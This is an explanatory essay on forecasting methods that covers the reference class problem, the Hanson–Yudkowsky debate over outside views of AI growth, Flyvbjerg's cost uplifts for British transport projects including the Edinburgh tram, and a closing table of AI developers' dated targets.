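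Where records exist, forecasters can also widen intervals by the size of past misses, without assuming that errors follow any particular curve. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tried this on small language models answering order-of-magnitude questions. The models' 99% intervals contained the answer only about 65% of the time. Using a set of 500 questions, the researchers measured how far each answer fell outside its interval, found the distance that covered 99% of cases, and added it to both ends of every new interval. On 500 new questions, the widened intervals contained the answer about 99% of the time.

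This method, called conformal prediction, works only if the new cases resemble the old ones, and its guarantee holds on average across cases, not for each one. It also needs more history than most planners have. A 98% interval requires at least 49 past forecasts with known outcomes, and a 90% interval requires at least nine. With only nine, the amount to add is the largest miss among them.

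## Choosing a reference class

Both of Kahneman and Tversky's corrections take the reference class as given. But every case belongs to many classes, and outcomes differ from one class to the next.

Suppose a publisher is considering a first novel by a well-known journalist. Of the last 1,000 first novels, 50 sold more than 15,000 copies. Of the last 100 books by well-known journalists, 40 did. The publisher might therefore put this book's chance of selling that well at 5% or 40%, but the true chance could lie outside that range. If ten books belonged to both groups, anywhere from none to all ten could have sold that well without changing either figure.

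Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The usual rule is to prefer the narrower class when one lies inside the other, but here neither class contains the other. Hans Reichenbach, who defined probability as a frequency, held that in such a case we should infer nothing from either class and must find out more about the cases that belong to both.

### Why a different theory of probability does not help

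It is tempting to blame Reichenbach's definition, since a frequency is always a frequency within some class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the other main interpretations of probability have the same trouble:

- The classical interpretation counts equally possible cases, so somebody has to decide what the cases are. If the novel either sells 15,000 copies or doesn't, the chance is one half. If its sales fall into one of five equal bands up to 25,000, the chance is two in five.
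- On the logical interpretation, probability is the degree to which evidence supports a claim, and it changes with the evidence one includes.
- On the propensity interpretation, it is the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome. The set-up might be "publishing a first novel" or "publishing this one with a large advertising budget".
- Subjectivists treat probability as a person's degree of belief. If they also tell people to match their beliefs to known frequencies, people need to know which frequencies.

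A subjectivist can avoid the problem by allowing any consistent set of beliefs. Hájek objects that such solutions leave it unclear why probability should guide anyone's decisions. He proposes treating conditional probability as basic. The chance is then 5% given that the book is a first novel and 40% given that a journalist wrote it, and these statements don't conflict. He concedes that this doesn't settle which probability to act on, which is what a forecaster needs to know.

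### Broad and narrow classes

Kahneman and Tversky treat the choice of reference class as a trade-off. A forecaster predicting a book's sales could compare it with other books by the same author, on the same topic, or of the same general type, such as hardcover novels. The broadest class gives the best estimate of the distribution of sales but may be too mixed for a meaningful comparison. The author's other books are the most natural comparison, but the new book's sales could easily fall outside their range. Kahneman and Tversky suggest that books on the same topic could be the best choice here, but they give no rule for deciding.

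The danger of a small class is easy to calculate. If the new case is like a random draw from the same source as n earlier ones, and ties are impossible, the chance that it falls outside their whole range is

2 ÷ (n + 1)

An author's fifth novel has a 40% chance of selling better than all four earlier ones or worse than all four. It would take 39 earlier novels to reduce that chance to 5%.

When a narrow class lies inside a broad one, the publisher can combine them. Suppose hardcover novels average 4,000 copies and this author's have averaged 9,000. Suppose also that authors' long-run averages have a standard deviation of 3,000 around the general average, and that each author's books have a standard deviation of 6,000 around his own average. The best weight for the author's record is then n ÷ (n + k), where n is the number of books in the record and k is the variance within an author's books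 divided by the variance between authors, here 36 ÷ 9, or 4.

| Earlier novels by the author | Weight on his own average | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5,000 copies |
| 4 | 50% | 6,500 copies |
| 16 | 80% | 8,000 copies |

This is regression toward the mean again, applied to the author's record instead of the editor's impression. It also explains why the narrowest class is often a poor choice on its own. One earlier success by the same author is a natural comparison, but it should get only a fifth of the weight.

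### Changing the quantity

When a project seems to have no comparable predecessors, Kahneman and Tversky suggest that the analyst ask about a different quantity. An expert asked what a new product will cost tends to break the total into components, which is the inside view. If he is asked instead by what percentage the cost will exceed the current budget, he is more likely to think of how far other development projects exceeded their budgets. The two questions are equivalent because he knows the budget. But the percentage is easier to compare across projects, because what makes a plan realistic is common to many kinds of project, while what determines a product's cost is specific to that product.

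Suppose four earlier products had budgets of $2 million, $10 million, $50 million and $400 million, and cost $3 million, $13 million, $80 million and $520 million. The ratios of cost to budget are 1.5, 1.3, 1.6 and 1.3, which suggests that a product with a budget of $30 million will cost between $39 million and $48 million. The costs alone vary too widely to give a useful estimate.

This works only if planners prepared the new budget the same way as the old ones. A team that has already added 40% because of past overruns would be correcting for them twice. Kahneman and Tversky also had not tested the change of units in an experiment. They say only that it could alter how people see the problem.

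Past cases can help a forecaster choose the unit of prediction, because a good unit gives similar values across cases. In Buehler and colleagues' experiment with the computer tutorial, students with a one-week deadline finished 2.7 days early on average, and those with a two-week deadline finished 4.9 days early. The two groups were more alike in the share of the available time they used, which was 61% and 65%. Two averages are thin evidence, but they suggest that a student with a three-week deadline should ask what fraction of the available time he usually uses.

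### Building a missing distribution

For long-range forecasts, Kahneman and Tversky build the missing distribution from related ones. One of their examples is England's share of the market for urban transport in 2000. Suppose England's shares in other advanced technologies averaged 8%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and the expert expected England's long decline in world trade to reduce them all by a quarter. The distribution for 2000 would then have an average of 6% and a standard deviation of 3 points. If the expert's estimate of the trend might itself be wrong by about 2 points, the standard deviation would rise only to √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the differences between technologies, which the expert can observe today. The method does not account for the chance that the new technology never finds a market.

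Kahneman and Tversky accept that some problems, such as predicting the demand for nuclear energy in 2000, have little or no distributional information. It is hard to see how they distinguish these from problems such as predicting England's share of a market in the same year, which seems just as unique. An expert forecasting nuclear demand could have asked by what percentage earlier long-range forecasts of energy demand had missed. With enough ingenuity one can find a reference class for almost anything, but the class may not be useful. Kahneman and Tversky claim only that distributional information gives "some protection against completely unrealistic predictions", not that it guarantees accuracy.

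### The dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, have argued since 2005 about when the outside view applies. Yudkowsky claimed on a mailing list that nobody can take an outside view of when AI will arrive, because the method needs past cases that are close to repeated draws from one source. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) nevertheless proposed a reference class made up of predictions of events that the predictor called unprecedented. One could count how many came true and how long they took.

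Yudkowsky answered in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* that someone who picks a reference class after framing the question, with an answer already in mind, will pick one that gives that answer. They could just as well use predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. He says an outside view comes from asking an expert what happened the last dozen times somebody tried much the same thing. Kahneman asked Seymour Fox this kind of question about other curriculum teams.

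Hanson replied that Kahneman and Lovallo set no such condition and had warned that people see their problems as unique even when useful comparisons exist. He added that the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement, just as simple linear models often beat expert judgment. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because researchers showed the strength of linear models on tasks such as predicting students' grades, where there are many similar cases to check them against, as Yudkowsky says the outside view requires.

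In 2008 Hanson applied the method to the largest changes in the history of growth. The table gives his figures as Yudkowsky (2010) reports them in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, along with the speed-ups calculated from them.

| Period | Began | What doubled | Doubling time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | Brain size | 34 million years | |
| Human hunters | 2 million BC | Population | 230,000 years | 148 times |
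| Farming | 4700 BC | Population | 860 years | 267 times |
| Industry | About 1730 | The economy | 58 years at first, now about 15 | 15 times at first, now 57 |

Hanson extrapolated to another transition, after which the economy would double every week or two. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Outside View’s Domain*, responded with a passage from Plato, in which Socrates reasons that because waking comes from sleeping, the living must come from the dead. Hanson (2008), in *Parsing The Parable*, took this as a reply to him and protested that he had never called his outside view the only one, the best one, or one that overrides every inside view. He thought the two kinds of view were typically about equally valuable.

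In his fullest answer, Yudkowsky examines what the experiments established. In one, people who described exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Yudkowsky accepts that such people should ask when they finished last time and then stop thinking about it, because this year differs from past years no more than they differ from one another. He doesn't think it follows that three or four transitions spread over half a billion years are the best guide to the next.

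Yudkowsky also shows how easily people can reach a different forecast by choosing a different reference class, and he calls the resulting contest "reference class tennis". Another writer had grouped the belief that AI will transform the world with other beliefs in a coming new world, which he said had always failed. Yudkowsky's own class would be changes in what does the designing, and its only members would be the origin of life and the arrival of human designers. Depending on the class chosen, the forecast is nothing, very fast growth, or something stranger than either.

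In the comments below that post, Hanson objected that he had discussed the subject for years and wasn't trying to end the argument. He sees inside and outside views as the ends of a continuum. He cares whether the categories a forecaster relies on have proved useful elsewhere, and he thought that "intelligence" and "self-improving" had less of a track record than Yudkowsky assumed. Yudkowsky's alternative for unprecedented events is a "weak inside view", in which the forecaster reasons about causes and draws only loose, qualitative conclusions.

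Yudkowsky makes the stronger argument about what the experiments support. But his condition is less restrictive than it sounds, because a class of very different cases can meet it as long as the new case is no more unusual than the others. Such a varied class produces a wide distribution. With only three past speed-ups, the chance that the next one falls outside their range is 2 ÷ 4, or 50%, even if the class is perfectly chosen. Dividing today's doubling time of 15 years by each of the speed-ups in the table gives new doubling times ranging from three weeks to a year. Hanson's figures are a reason to take very fast growth seriously, but they cannot support a forecast of one to two weeks.

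The condition can also fail when the task is familiar. For example, students finished the computer tutorial much earlier than the habits they remembered would suggest.

### A term that covers too much

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, once admired the outside view but later decided that the phrase was harmful. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo (2021) lists what he has heard people call the outside view. The list includes using reference classes, extending a trend, deferring to experts or markets, averaging several methods, shifting an estimate to offset a suspected bias, and distrusting a claim because it sounds weird. One model of AI timelines appears both on this list and on his list of inside views. He guesses that only about 20% of uses of the phrase involve a reference class.

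Kokotajlo's main complaint is that calling other methods "the outside view" gives them credibility they have not earned. Someone who suspects that people in his field are too excited about AI may add ten years to his forecast and call this the outside view. But he has chosen the ten years by intuition and has not looked for biases in the other direction. Kokotajlo wants people to name the method they are using, whether it is a reference class, an analogy, a trend, deference, or a wild guess.

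Extending a trend shows why the difference matters. Muehlhauser (2013), in *Model Combination and Adjustment*, gives the example of the speed of single computer processors, which had risen for decades through several changes of hardware. Extending the trend meant predicting more of the same, while engineers who understood the problem of heat could predict a break around 2005. It came in 2004. However many yearly figures it contains, one long trend is a single case, and it cannot show how often trends of that kind end. (The engineers' success was not complete either. A researcher whom Muehlhauser asked to check found that the industry's reports had warned of the obstacles and their timing, but had gone on publishing processor speeds that proved far too high.)

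Reviewers of Kokotajlo's post thought he went too far. One argued that people also misuse "truth" and "capitalism", and that the purpose of tabooing a word is to recall what it was for, not to give it up. Another still found it useful to distinguish arguments based on patterns from arguments based on mechanisms. Muehlhauser had earlier proposed the smaller change of saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that there are others. These are reasonable points about conversation, but the psychological evidence is about the outcomes of similar cases, so a forecaster who cites it should be able to name the cases.

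### Evidence from forecasting tournaments

Some questions, such as whether a president will leave office by a certain date, have past cases but no obvious reference class. From 2011 to 2015 an American intelligence research agency sponsored forecasting tournaments on questions of this kind. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, report on a training module that some of the forecasters received. The module took less than an hour and taught the use of comparison classes, among other techniques.

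Over the four years, forecasters given an hour of training had Brier scores 6 to 11% better than those of untrained forecasters, a small gain but a remarkable one for so little training. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability of an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For a forecaster whose probabilities are accurate, cutting the score by 10%, from 0.20 to 0.18, is like going from being right 72% of the time to 76%.

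The result does not show how much of the gain came from comparison classes, because the module also taught people to update on new information and review past forecasts, among other things. Chang and colleagues left separating these effects to future research. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, came closer to isolating the role of comparison classes by analyzing forecasters' written explanations. The best forecasters used more comparison classes, and training moved other people's explanations in the same direction. But the best forecasters also differed in other ways, such as weighing conflicting considerations more, so using comparison classes may be a sign of a careful forecaster rather than a cause of accuracy.

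Still, these forecasters had to choose their own reference classes, and could have argued endlessly about them. The trained ones did better, which is some evidence against Yudkowsky's view that a class has to be obvious to be useful. Most of the questions closed within months, so we can learn little from this about forecasts decades ahead.

### Using several classes at once

An obvious response to reference class tennis is to use all the classes people propose. Muehlhauser recommends weighting each class by its relevance, combining them, and then adjusting the result for what is known about the particular case. For example, a visitor choosing a restaurant might combine its reviews, a friend's opinion and his own liking for Asian food. He should then adjust the result if he has just eaten a fruit that makes sour things taste sweet for an hour.

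*Combining forecasts* works through a forecast of whether a book would stay among the top three sellers. The class with the most cases was the least similar to the book, and one of the more similar classes contained only two books, one of which had stayed in the top three. The paper proposes giving each class a single score out of ten for size and similarity, then weighting its forecast by that score. If a class scoring six gives 70% and a class scoring three gives 50%, the combined forecast is (6 × 70 + 3 × 50) ÷ 9, or about 63%.

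Averaging makes sense when the classes are rival descriptions of the same thing. It goes wrong when they carry different information. Suppose 10% of all novels sell more than 15,000 copies, but 40% of those with large advertising budgets do, and 40% of those whose authors have had a bestseller. The average for a novel with both advantages is 40%, as if the second advantage added nothing. Each one raises the odds from 1 to 9 to 2 to 3, a factor of six. If the two are independent, both among the books that sell well and among those that don't, the odds become

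(1 ÷ 9) × 6 × 6 = 4

or an 80% chance. Publishers tend to advertise authors who have sold before, so the advantages overlap and the truth is probably somewhere between 40% and 80%.

Averaging can also hide a disagreement between reference classes. If one class suggests two years and another suggests ten, the average is six years, which neither class may support. Mixing the two distributions is better because it keeps both possibilities.

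Statisticians face a related problem when they combine models. Bayesian model averaging weights each model by the probability that it is the correct one. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post describes a 2011 paper by Monteith and others on why this often does worse than cruder methods. Bayesian model averaging assumes that exactly one model is right, so as data accumulate it can settle on a single bad one. Weighting combinations of models instead improved the results. A forecaster with three reference classes rarely has enough data to weight combinations of them, but should hesitate for the same reason to put all his weight on the class that seems best.

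Using several reference classes does not stop a forecaster from reaching the conclusion they want. If one class gives 5% and another gives 40%, the forecaster can choose weights that produce any figure in between.

### Detecting a class chosen to fit the answer

The simplest safeguard, which follows from Yudkowsky's 2005 complaint, is for the forecaster to write down the rule for membership before looking at any outcomes, or to let someone who doesn't know what result he hopes for choose the class. If he has already looked, he can check whether the forecast changes under a few similar definitions. If it moves from 5% to 40% when "first novels" becomes "books by journalists", it depends more on the definition than on the evidence.

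Another check, based on Yudkowsky's barrel, is to give people short descriptions of the cases, including the new one, and ask which is the odd one out. If everyone picks the new case, the argument is an analogy. Yudkowsky also suggests removing the labels and listing the bare events. "The economy began doubling faster after 1730" sounds like weaker evidence about AI than "the last growth transition" does.

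A reference class should also be able to predict any one of its members from the others. Without industry, Hanson's table has two speed-ups, of 148 and 267 times. Applied to farming's doubling time of 860 years, they predict an industrial economy that doubles every three to six years. It actually took 58 years to double at first, and still takes about 15.

Finally, a reference class in which every case had the same outcome may be misleading, because the outcome may have helped determine which cases were included. If a prophecy of a new world came true, for example, people would soon classify it as history or engineering instead of prophecy. Even without this selection, a run of failures is weaker evidence than it seems. With a success rate of 14%, 20 independent predictions would all fail about one time in 20.

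## Reference class forecasting in public projects

Transport ministries have less trouble finding a reference class than most forecasters, because they can look up what hundreds of finished roads, railways and bridges cost. Bent Flyvbjerg, a planning researcher then at Aalborg University in Denmark, turned the outside view into a routine for using such records. He calls it reference class forecasting, and it has three steps:

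1. Identify a class of past projects, large enough for meaningful statistics and similar enough to the new project for a fair comparison.
2. Establish how outcomes were distributed in that class.
3. Compare the new project with the distribution to find its most likely outcome.

### What the three steps leave out

The 1977 procedure also included an expert's intuitive estimate, weighted by predictability (ρ). Flyvbjerg's procedure omits both steps. In practice, planners estimate the cost in their usual way, and an appraiser adds an uplift, a percentage based on the overruns of past projects. Flyvbjerg still describes this in the terms of the 1977 procedure, as regressing the best guess toward the class average and widening the interval to match that of the class. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) gives the same description.

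The method regresses the percentage overrun rather than the cost. A 40% uplift raises the estimates for two railways from £100 million and £1 billion to £140 million and £1.4 billion, which widens the gap between them. The regression is complete, so every project gets the figure for its class, as if ρ were zero, and the interval keeps its full width. The planners' detailed knowledge still matters because it produces the base estimate, but the method ignores their opinion that this project will overrun less than the others.

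Applying the same uplift to every project in a class is a sensible default. The five-step formula leaves much of the planners' shared optimism in place when ρ is high, whereas an uplift removes all of it. The heavy tails of cost distributions also make ρ hard to estimate. But a uniform uplift ignores any real signs that one project is riskier than another. Flyvbjerg would allow a smaller uplift only when managers have evidence that their cost estimates are significantly better than those for past projects in the class.

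### Overruns and uplifts

The table gives Flyvbjerg's figures for average cost overruns, after removing inflation, and the uplifts he calculated for the British government.

| | Average overrun | Standard deviation (points) | Uplift for a 50% chance of staying within budget | Uplift for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 44.7% | 38.4 | 40% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33.8% | 62.4 | 23% | 55% |
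| Roads | 20.4% | 29.9 | 15% | 32% |

Demand forecasts were also poor. On average, railways carried 51.4% fewer passengers than forecast, while road traffic was 9.5% higher than forecast. A railway with the average error in both cost and passengers carries about a third as many passengers per pound spent as forecast (0.486 ÷ 1.447).

The uplifts come straight from the distribution of past overruns. Of 172 completed roads, 80% overran by 32% or less, so adding 32% to a new road's estimate should give it an 80% chance of staying within budget. A £100 million motorway gets a budget of £132 million, or £115 million if the ministry accepts an even chance of an overrun. A £300 million metro gets £471 million or £420 million. (Flyvbjerg prints £504 million instead of £471 million, but that figure matches the 68% uplift for a 90% chance.)

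Flyvbjerg recommends the 50% level for investors with many projects, since savings on some can pay for overruns on others. That level is too low, because it covers only the median overrun, and these investors need to cover the average, which is higher. Suppose a ministry builds 100 roads, each estimated at £100 million. The 50% level adds an uplift of 15%, giving the ministry £11.5 billion, but with an average overrun of 20.4% the roads will cost £12.04 billion, leaving it £540 million short. For 100 bridges and tunnels with the same estimated cost, it would be about £1.1 billion short.

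### Edinburgh's Line 2 in 2004

In 2003 the British Treasury told appraisers to correct for optimism with explicit adjustments based on data from past projects. The Department for Transport then hired Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi to calculate these adjustments, called uplifts. From August 2004, local authorities seeking the department's funding for transport projects had to take the uplifts into account.

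The first recorded use came that October, in a review of the planned Edinburgh Tram Line 2. The promoter, a council-owned company called Transport Initiatives Edinburgh, had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added £64 million, or 25%, for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. A committee of the Scottish Parliament asked the engineering firm Ove Arup to check the business case.

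Arup applied the uplifts for rail, which came from a class of 46 past projects. For a 50% chance of staying within budget, Line 2 needed £357 million (£255 million × 1.40). For an 80% chance, it needed £400 million (£255 million × 1.57). Arup thought even these figures were probably too low, because the uplifts apply to estimates made at the decision to build, and Line 2 had not yet reached its outline business case. It concluded that the promoter's estimate was optimistic.

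We cannot check this forecast against what Edinburgh eventually spent, because the later business cases covered a different set of routes. Phase 1a would run from the airport to Newhaven, and Phase 1b from Roseburn to Granton.

### The business cases of 2005 and 2007

Flyvbjerg later examined those business cases for a public inquiry. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2018) describes a draft from May 2005 that claimed more than 95% certainty that the project would stay within its funding, which exceeded the base cost by 54%. But past rail projects had needed 57% above the base cost for an 80% chance of staying within funding. The risk of exceeding the funding was therefore more than 20%, at least four times what the draft claimed.

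The planners had reached their figure partly by choosing a favorable reference class. In an earlier review for the Treasury, the consultancy Mott MacDonald had divided civil engineering projects into a standard class, with uplifts of up to 44%, and a non-standard class, with uplifts of up to 66%. The planners put the tram in the standard class, which consisted of three road projects. They argued that the non-standard class did not reflect 40 years of British experience with light rail. They then cut the 44% uplift to 24%, citing progress in managing 237 identified risks.

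The final business case, of December 2007, included no uplift for optimism. It relied on a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws thousands of combinations of possible problems, using the staff's own estimates of how likely and costly each one is. The planners concluded from this that an allowance of 15% would be enough with 90% certainty. Based on the 46 past rail projects, the same certainty required an allowance of 68%. When the national agency Transport Scotland remarked that an earlier allowance of 12% looked optimistic for a rail project, the promoters replied that their procurement method gave this project a different risk profile.

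In the end, the tram overran by 52% in real terms. This was an ordinary result for a railway, between the 40% that half of past projects had stayed within and the 57% that four-fifths had. One project cannot prove that the rail figures were right, and even a budget with a true 90% chance of being enough will fail one time in ten. But 52% is so far above 15% that bad luck is not a convincing explanation. (Flyvbjerg was judging the project by uplifts he had calculated himself, though anyone can check the arithmetic.)

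Following the official guidance would not have kept the project within budget either. For a project at this stage, the guidance required the average risk from the simulation plus 6% of the resulting total. The planners claimed to have allowed more than this, but Flyvbjerg and Budzier calculated that the guidance required £72.6 million on a base cost of £528.4 million for both phases, while the planners had allowed £51.6 million. Even £72.6 million is only 14% of the base cost.

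The guidance reduced the uplift for rail in stages, from 66% before the feasibility study to 40% when planners choose between options and 6% at detailed design. Flyvbjerg and Budzier object that the 40% came from overruns measured from the final decision to build. The guidance thus applied the 40% uplift to an earlier stage and dropped it at the stage where the data were relevant.

Estimates become more accurate as planning advances, but this can happen slowly. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) cites a RAND Corporation study of 44 chemical plants that used new processes. Construction cost more than twice the initial estimate, and managers still underestimated the remaining cost at every later stage.

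### Promoters who understate costs on purpose

An uplift can correct for strategic misrepresentation as well as honest optimism, because it is based on how far the actual costs of earlier projects exceeded their promoters' estimates. The appraiser does not need to know why the two differed. If one promoter sincerely believes that a railway will cost £100 million, and another expects £140 million but says £100 million, a 40% uplift gives both a budget of £140 million.

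This works only as long as promoters keep understating costs by the same amount. If the second promoter starts estimating £80 million, the uplift raises the figure only to £112 million. One objection that Park (2021) collects in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* is that planners may become more optimistic because they know somebody will adjust their forecasts. The ministry can recalculate the uplift from newer projects, but these take years to finish.

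A uniform uplift also puts honest promoters at a disadvantage. A promoter who correctly estimates £140 million will see the figure raised to £196 million, and will still lose to a rival who estimates £100 million for the same railway. The ministry may get its total budget right, but it will be no better at choosing which railways to build.

Flyvbjerg therefore thinks the method has little potential on its own where misrepresentation is the main problem. He wants independent reviews, financial risk for forecasters, and professional or even criminal penalties for people who consistently produce misleading forecasts. Kahneman was more hopeful. He told Park in 2015 that the method also reduces deliberate distortion, provided independent agencies do the checking, so he and Flyvbjerg disagree less than it first appears. The Edinburgh case shows why independent checking matters, since the planners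 chose their own reference class and argued their uplift down to zero.

An allowance can also fail because managers spend it when they don't need to. Flyvbjerg quotes a saying in the construction business that reserves will be spent simply because they are there, and recommends tight contracts and cost control alongside the uplifts. Unnecessary spending is hard to detect. If a road could have cost £110 million but its managers spend the full budget of £115 million, the records will show no overrun and the uplift will look accurate. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) stresses that the method is meant to improve the estimate and does not make the project cheaper.

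### Evidence that the method works

Neither the 1977 report nor the experiment that Flyvbjerg describes in support of the method tested it. In the experiment, new college students expected, on average, to do better than 84% of their peers. Another group, who first answered questions about their own and their peers' entrance scores, gave ratings 20% lower. This suggests that asking people about others can reduce overconfidence, but the students weren't forecasting projects or using a distribution of past outcomes.

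In *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) compared reference class forecasting with Monte Carlo simulation and with earned value management, which projects the final cost and date from the work done and money spent so far. Reference class forecasting did best for both cost and time. But Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues report in *Reference class forecasting*, a 2025 review of 61 articles, that the data came from a single construction project. The method did better only when the projects in the class were similar enough to the one being forecast.

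Most tests of this kind apply the method to finished projects. Park points out that these tests are a limited guide to how the method performs on forecasts of an uncertain future. In particular, they cannot show whether promoters would have changed their estimates in response.

Park instead studied budgets that governments actually used for large transport projects approved after 2003 and completed before 2019. The British projects used reference class forecasting, while the American ones used Monte Carlo simulation.

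| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 39 | 68 |
| Intended chance of staying within budget | 50% | 70% |
| Share that stayed within budget | 62% | 53% |
| Average overrun | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Standard deviation of overruns (points) | 39.7 | 27.2 |

The British budgets were about as safe as the government intended. With only 39 projects, the difference between 62% and 50% could be chance. The American budgets were much less safe than intended, and that gap is probably too large to be chance. This is good evidence that the British method produced better calibrated budgets, though the two countries may differ in other ways. When Park raised the British budgets to the American level of caution, the difference in average overruns was statistically significant for all projects together, but not at the usual 5% level for roads alone.

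Park's most striking result is that the average British overrun fell from 38% before the method to 5% after it. This comparison is weaker, because the earlier figure comes from Mott MacDonald's review of 50 large public projects of many kinds, while 35 of Park's 39 projects were roads. In Flyvbjerg's data, roads overran by only 20.4% on average. If nothing had changed except that every road budget now included the 15% uplift, the average overrun would have been

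1.204 ÷ 1.15 − 1 ≈ 4.7%

Park's average for British roads was 4.66%. The close match is partly luck, since Flyvbjerg's roads came from several countries and we do not know whether every British budget included an uplift of exactly 15%. But the match suggests that the uplift accounts for the whole improvement on roads, and that the underlying estimates were no better than before.

Park also concludes that the method makes forecasts more stable, but the figures do not support this. British overruns varied more than American ones, with British projects ranging from 58% under budget to 176% over. Correcting the average left large individual errors, as it did with the students' predictions for the computer tutorial, so a city building one tram still faces most of the risk.

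Park's study covers only completed projects, so it leaves out those that governments canceled, which may include some of the worst. It also misses cost increases during planning, before the projects were fully designed.

Other evaluations are mostly favorable. Cantarelli and colleagues describe work on 420 public buildings in Turkey in which reference class forecasting gave the best forecasts before the design stage, while statistical models did better once detailed estimates were available. A study of 110 Icelandic transport projects found no pressing need for the method, perhaps because existing forecasts were fairly accurate. In a simulation by Robert Bordley, combining the reference class with a model of the project gave a smaller error than using either alone. This supports Kahneman and Tversky's idea that a forecaster should weight both kinds of information.

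A study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank found that applying an uplift to the cost estimates did not improve the projects' economic performance overall. The higher estimates would have stopped some projects that lost money, but also some that were worth building. An accurate cost forecast helps a government choose well only if the benefit forecast is good too.

### Whether the cause of overruns matters

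Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, who study construction, reject the view that biased forecasts are the main cause of overruns. Cantarelli and colleagues summarize the case that Love and others have made. They attribute overruns to complexity, uncertainty and the limits of human foresight, and note that estimators can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. They also suggest that groups preparing an estimate together may correct one another's biases. (One of the review's authors, Jeffrey Pinto, has written with Love on this subject.)

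Flyvbjerg and several co-authors replied sharply that the root cause is behavioral bias, and that Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui had broken each of five rules for studying overruns properly. Flyvbjerg had made the more persuasive argument in 2009 with Garbuio and Lovallo. The three accepted that complexity, scope changes and unexpected geology add to costs, but asked why planners fail, on average, to anticipate them. If complex projects regularly cost more than planned, an unbiased planner would learn to allow for the extra cost.

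The cause of overruns matters less for setting an uplift than the tone of the dispute suggests. If complexity reliably adds 40% to the cost of railways, the budget needs another 40%, just as it would if optimism were to blame. The cause matters more for preventing overruns and for judging how long an uplift will stay accurate. If late design changes cause most overruns and a ministry stops allowing them, uplifts based on older projects will be too large. Past projects may also be a poor guide to a new technology. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* describes the method as inapplicable to nuclear plants with radically different designs.

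### British guidance in 2025 and 2026

The UK government published a new edition of the *Green Book*, the Treasury's general manual on appraisal, in February 2026 and has withdrawn the earlier editions. Dunton (2026), in *Treasury unveils streamlined Green Book guidance*, reports that the new text is 40% shorter and includes changes meant to spread investment more evenly between regions. The London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review* describes the new edition's analytical foundations as consistent with earlier editions.

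In separate advice on optimism, the UK government's *Green Book supplementary guidance* tells appraisers to adjust costs, benefits and durations using data from past or similar projects, and then to allow for what is unusual about the present one. It supplies generic uplifts for use only when better data are lacking. The Edinburgh planners used the same permission to adjust for their project's special features, so it still matters a good deal who checks the adjustment.

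Flyvbjerg and Budzier found in 2018 that the department's transport guidance still used the 2004 uplift figures. In a larger set of rail projects, they found lower overruns at the 40% level but higher ones at the 80% level, so the old uplifts understated the risk of a severe overrun. The UK government's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* criticizes one alternative to uplifts, the traditional fixed contingency (often 10% of the estimate), as arbitrary. It calls another, Monte Carlo simulation, a "semi outside view" because the simulation still relies on the project manager's assumptions.

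New data are useful only if they reflect how planners now estimate. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017), by Flyvbjerg and two colleagues, leaves out projects begun before 1993 because forecasts had become more accurate after a reform that year. Britain has a further difficulty because its recent budgets already include uplifts. If the ministry saw that its roads now overrun by only 5% and cut the uplift from 15% to 5%, the average overrun would return to about 15%. To avoid this, it has to measure each overrun from the estimate without the uplift.

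## Developers' forecasts of their own AI projects

An AI company that announces a date for one of its own systems is forecasting its own work. Its managers have a plan, control the staff and computers, and know the project in detail, all of which Kahneman and Tversky expected to encourage the inside view. Outsiders who forecast when someone will build such a system have no schedule of their own to base the forecast on. If the planning fallacy affects AI forecasts, it should be easiest to find in developers' own dates.

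A project's completion date can be a target as well as a forecast. A manager may choose a date he thinks his team has only a 30% chance of meeting because it makes people work faster, and missing it would not mean he misjudged how long the work would take. To tell whether a missed date reflects the planning fallacy, we need to know how confident the developer was of meeting it, and developers rarely give a probability.

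### Seven dated targets

| Target | Time allowed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth: a significant advance on at least one problem of machine intelligence | Summer of 1956 | The joint study hardly took place |
| Japan's Fifth Generation project: computers that reason, converse and translate | 1982 to 1992 | Ended on time, but fell well short on language |
| Tesla: a car drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | October 2016 to end of 2017 | Missed |
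| Tesla: more than a million driverless taxis | April 2019 to end of 2020 | Missed |
| OpenAI: solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence | July 2023 to July 2027 | Open, but OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024 |
| OpenAI: an automated research intern | October 2025 to September 2026 | Met, by the company's own measurements |
| OpenAI: an automated AI researcher | October 2025 to March 2028 | Open |

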